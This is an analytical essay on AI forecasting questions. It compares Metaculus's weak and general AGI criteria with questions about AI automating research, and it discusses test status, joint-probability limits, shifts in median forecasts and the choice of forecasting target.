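The most direct measures of automation are mostly private. For several, including capital share and subversion incidents, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which might produce industry-wide aggregates. Forecasters could use these aggregates if they were published. But because there are only a handful of large AI companies, a change in one company's accounting could move the total considerably.

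OpenAI has started to publish some measures voluntarily. On November 18, 2026, the day after it reported High, it released data on how much its researchers use agents, what that use costs relative to human labor, how the researchers divide their time, and how many experiments they run. These overlap with several of the proposed metrics. A platform could now ask what OpenAI will report a year from now about how its researchers divide their time. Forecasters would have a starting value, and the measure could move gradually in either direction. They would still have to allow for OpenAI changing the measure or no longer publishing it.

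## How these questions differ from the questions about general AI

Two broader Metaculus questions have drawn far more forecasters than any question about automated coding or research. Question 3479, about the first "weakly general" AI system, had about 1,700 forecasters in June 2026, and question 5121, about the first "general" one, had about 1,900. Question 406 had 627 the year before. Each of the two broader questions lists four tests, and the answer is the date of the first system that can pass all four. These criteria are much more specific than the term "AGI", although people often quote the two medians as dates for AGI.

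| Question | Test | What the system must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Turing test | Pass as human in typed conversation, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Arguably met |
| Weak AGI | Winograd schemas | Score 90% on sentences where common sense decides what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| Weak AGI | SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score met, training condition doubtful |
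| Weak AGI | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No known demonstration |
| General AI | Turing test | Pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio | No known demonstration |
| General AI | Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No known demonstration |
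| General AI | MMLU | Average 90% on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects | Met |
| General AI | APPS | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably within reach, no agreed score |

In both cases the system must be "unified". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a copy of question 5121, preserves Metaculus's explanation that the system should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question or name the car's parts while assembling them. That excludes four specialized programs behind one menu, but not a single network that a company has trained on exactly these four tasks.

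Under the wording that Manifold copied, question 5121 can resolve without a public demonstration if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria, or if the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote that it does. The answer is the date someone first described the system publicly, which could be long before the vote.

### The tests that remain

By February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick thought that AI had met three of the four conditions for weak AGI, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single system to meet all the conditions. A newer model could presumably match these three results, though someone would still have to test it. When AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA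 CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, its entry for the Turing test cited only evidence from earlier GPT models.

The SAT condition is also less settled than Mollick's count suggests. Companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which very likely includes more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. Metaculus would probably have to ignore the limit on SAT exams in the training data for any leading model to qualify.

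Mollick's claim about GPT-4.5 is consistent with *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which tested the model with and without instructions to adopt a human persona. Whether that experiment was hard enough is debatable. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considered this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who knows chatbots could ask for help making a chemical weapon, and the way an ordinary commercial model refused might show that it wasn't human. A company may therefore have to build a special version for the test.

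The clearest gap is in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that its specialized game-playing program reached the last of the 24 rooms in 60% of runs, after a median of 43 million frames. An older method, Go-Explore, reached it in 62% of runs, after a median of 42 million. At 60 frames a second, the 100-hour limit is 21.6 million frames, so both methods took about twice the allowed time if the paper counts every frame on the screen. An agent that returned to earlier rooms by reloading a saved game would also break the rule about using standard controls.

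General models may now be more likely to pass than these specialists. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play in June. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. So the weak AGI question may still be open mainly because nobody has published a qualifying run of the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

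The general AI question has two requirements that are harder to meet. In the newer Turing test that *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes, 284 people took part in five-minute rounds, while question 5121 requires a two-hour conversation. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that short exchanges don't expose weaknesses in long-term coherence and abstract reasoning. Nobody seems to have shown a general AI system controlling a robot that builds the model Ferrari, either. The kit has many small parts, and the system has to work autonomously.

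The coding test is much closer to what AI can already do. According to UK Government BEIS's *APPS*, a guide to the benchmark, the test has 3,000 interview-level problems, similar to those that companies set job applicants. To score 90%, a system must therefore solve 2,700 of them, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's system had won a top programming contest by 2026, so these problems should be easy for the best models. But AI companies now mostly report results on harder tests. A Metaculus question from August 2022 about the best scores on the easiest APPS problems was still unresolved in June 2026, six months after its scheduled resolution. If more than a tenth of the interview problems have faulty checks, no system can reach 90% by solving the problems correctly.

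### Why the slowest test sets the date

If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which a system first passes each test, the answer can't come before the latest of them. The chance of passing all four by a date t therefore obeys

P(all four by t) ≤ min P(Tᵢ ≤ t)

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 99% chance of passing the MMLU test by the end of 2028, 98% for coding, 75% for the long Turing test and 40% for robotics. The chance of passing all four is at most 40%. If the tests are independent, it is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.75 × 0.40, or 29%. Progress in AI helps with all of them, so the true figure is probably between 29% and 40%, before accounting for the "unified" condition.

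If this forecaster becomes completely certain about coding, the 29% rises to 30% and the ceiling stays at 40%. If the robotics figure rises from 40% to 60%, the 29% rises to 44%. Even the best coding agent would therefore barely change the forecast on the general AI question, except as evidence about the other tests.

The median for the joint test also can't be earlier than the median for any single test, and it is usually later than all of them. If four independent tests each have a median of 2030, the chance of passing all four by then is one in sixteen.

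Metaculus forecasters seem to expect coding to come before general AI. In July 2025, 140 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) gave a median of April 5, 2027. Competition-level problems are harder than interview-level ones, although the required score is lower. Yet the median for general AI in February 2025 was three years later than the coding median.

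### Research without a robot, and tests without research

An AI could take over AI research while the general AI question remained open. Researchers work mostly on computers, so an AI could replace them without being able to assemble anything. It also wouldn't need to pretend to be human, and a company might train it not to. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an internal model had generated a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra had formalized and verified it. Work like this doesn't count toward meeting question 5121's criteria.

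The best objection is that automated researchers would soon solve robotics too. They might, but robots also need hands, sensors and time to practice, and faster AI software research may not speed up hardware manufacturing nearly as much. Someone would also have to demonstrate the model-car task, unless the developers' statement or the committee's vote was enough to resolve the question.

A system could also pass the tests and still be a poor researcher. Three of them involve answering set questions or following instructions, and none requires weeks of work on a problem nobody has solved. The two-hour conversation is the only test in which a judge could ask the system to design an experiment. Even then, the system only has to be as convincing as the human participants, most of whom presumably couldn't design a good one.

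### How the medians moved

The copies of the two questions show large movements in both directions.

| Question | Date of copy | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Years until median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | January 28, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | Sept 2025 to Oct 2029 | 1,554 | 1.9 |
| Weak AGI | June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | Nov 2026 to Mar 2032 | about 1,700 | 2.0 |
| Weak AGI | October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | Sept 2026 to Nov 2029 | about 1,800 | 0.9 |
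| General AI | February 22, 2025 | April 4, 2030 | Oct 2026 to Apr 2038 | 1,499 | 5.1 |
| General AI | February 26, 2026 | April 2033 | not listed | about 1,800 | 7.1 |
| General AI | March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | not listed | about 1,800 | 6.5 |
| General AI | June 20, 2026 | February 2033 | Mar 2029 to Jun 2041 | about 1,900 | 6.7 |
| General AI | October 26, 2026 | November 8, 2030 | Mar 2028 to Oct 2036 | about 1,900 | 4.0 |

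The October figures may be up to three months older than their date, because a copy from July 26 appears to have the same weak AGI median.

An earlier swing was much larger than these. In the early 2020s, The Decoder reported that the median forecast for weak AGI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

In the just under 17 months between January 2025 and June 2026, the weak AGI median moved 18 months later. The expected wait hardly changed, so the passing of time alone could explain the move. The general AI median moved almost three years later over a similar period, which is too much for the passing of time alone to explain. Recent forecasters on that question had become more cautious while AI was getting much better at coding.

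The only visible change to the criteria made the question easier, so it doesn't explain this caution. The wording that Manifold copied requires at least 75% on every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. Under that rule, a model that did well on 56 subjects could fail because of a bad answer key for the remaining one. An article kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, still quoted the 75% requirement when the median was in mid-2030, but Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that it had been removed by February 2026. Removing it could only make the forecast date earlier, yet the median in February 2026 was three years later than in February 2025.

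The discussion on the page doesn't explain the movements either. The median moved seven months earlier between February 26 and March 15, 2026, while the number of comments stayed at 650. Forecasters can vote on factors that might change the date, and the most popular was a Chinese war with Taiwan, with 83 votes in February and 84 in March. The page lists the war as making general AI arrive *earlier*, presumably by mistake. In any case, a possible future war can't explain a change that had already happened.

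More is known about the months when both medians fell. Cotra wrote in August that AI had proved many mathematical theorems in a short time, which led her to revisit forecasts she had made in January. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Forecasters could reasonably move a general AI date earlier after a surprise like that, even without news about robots. GPT-6 Astra is a less certain cause, because OpenAI released it in September and the weak AGI median had apparently fallen by July.

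A small group could have produced much of the change. When a question has 1,900 forecasters, the 44 most recent account for about 40% of the weight in the community prediction. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) is due to close in December 2199, so under the site's default rule a forecast could stay in the calculation for almost 18 years before Metaculus withdrew it.

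### The gap between April 2028 and general AI

Question 406, about an AI that can build a system that builds AI, had a median of April 4, 2028 in late 2025. The median for general AI was two years later than that date in the February 2025 copy, five years later in February 2026, and two years and seven months later in October 2026. The median for weak AGI was two months after question 406's in June 2026 and seven months before it in October. Anyone quoting one of these gaps should say which copies it comes from.

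The gap does suggest that forecasters don't treat the two events as the same. It can't tell us how long they expect to wait between them, even if the same people answered both questions on the same day. Suppose they see three equally likely futures:

| Future | AI that builds AI | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2033 | 6 years |
| B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| C | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |

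The medians are 2028 and 2033, five years apart. But in two of the three futures the wait is one year, so the median wait is one year.

Different people answered the two questions, and that alone can shift a date by many years. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 tournament that asked about advanced AI, using a joint test similar to Metaculus's. About 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records on political and economic questions, gave a median of 2060, while about 23 experts gave a median of 2046.

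Question wording can also produce odd results. In the October 2026 copy, Metaculus showed a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, from 357 forecasters. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't add exactly, and the crowds differ, but the result makes sense if some forecasters expect superintelligent AI before an AI that can assemble the model Ferrari, as the general AI question requires.

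### Which target to forecast

For someone worried about AI speeding up its own development, research automation is the better target because it could start the acceleration, whereas a warning tied to a robot might arrive after the acceleration had begun. AI 2027 uses a target of this kind. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the April 2026 update to AI 2027 forecast an automated coder, an AI able to do an AI company's coding in place of people, and that Daniel Kokotajlo's date for it was 2028.

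Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, leaving no clear way to judge the prediction. The same problem arose in September, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society pointed out that he gave no definition or test. Question 5121 may have flaws, but it is harder to settle with an announcement.

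Outsiders can check the outcome of the general AI question more easily than the outcomes of the research questions. They can watch a robot build a car or check answers to 3,000 programming problems, but they mostly can't see how much of a company's research AI does. The general AI question also has a record going back to August 2020 and about forty times as many participants as Manifold's AI-research ladder.

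The other argument for broad questions is that much of the economy is physical. Metaculus asks what the US employment-to-population ratio will be five years after AGI. In the October copy, the median of 28 forecasts was 39.7%, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. An AI that could only do research and office work might not reduce employment that far. But if slow progress in robotics delays the AGI date, the five years will start after office work has changed, and the forecast will miss the beginning of the effect on employment.

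Some broad definitions of AI don't require a robot. The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters, as Lee describes it, counts an AI as AGI when it beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050, later than Metaculus's date for general AI, even though only the Metaculus question requires a robot. The panel's membership and demanding standard evidently affect the date more than the robot requirement does. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Dario Amodei's similarly broad definition of "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has every interface available to a person working virtually. This definition includes research, but a platform would need a judge to decide when an AI had met it.

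The two kinds of question are most useful together, as long as no one treats one as a substitute for the other. A platform could ask how many months will pass between AI automating AI research and the general AI question resolving. Forecasters who expect automated research to solve the remaining problems quickly would then have to predict a short gap.

Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* are betting on whether the AI that resolves Metaculus question 5121 will fall short of AGI. The market's creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new capabilities for itself, might meet the question's criteria. When question 5121 resolves, the creator will resolve the market to no if they feel comfortable calling the system AGI and to yes if that seems absurd. In doubtful cases, the creator may poll some AI safety researchers. The rough standard is whether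 anything other than scale and resources prevents the AI from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war.

The price was 76% in April 2026, but only seven people had traded. The market also covers only the risk that the criteria are too easy. If the robotics requirement makes them too hard, the question will stay open while AI improves in every other way, and the system that eventually builds the car will probably look much like AGI. A trader who expects robotics to come last therefore has a reason to buy NO.
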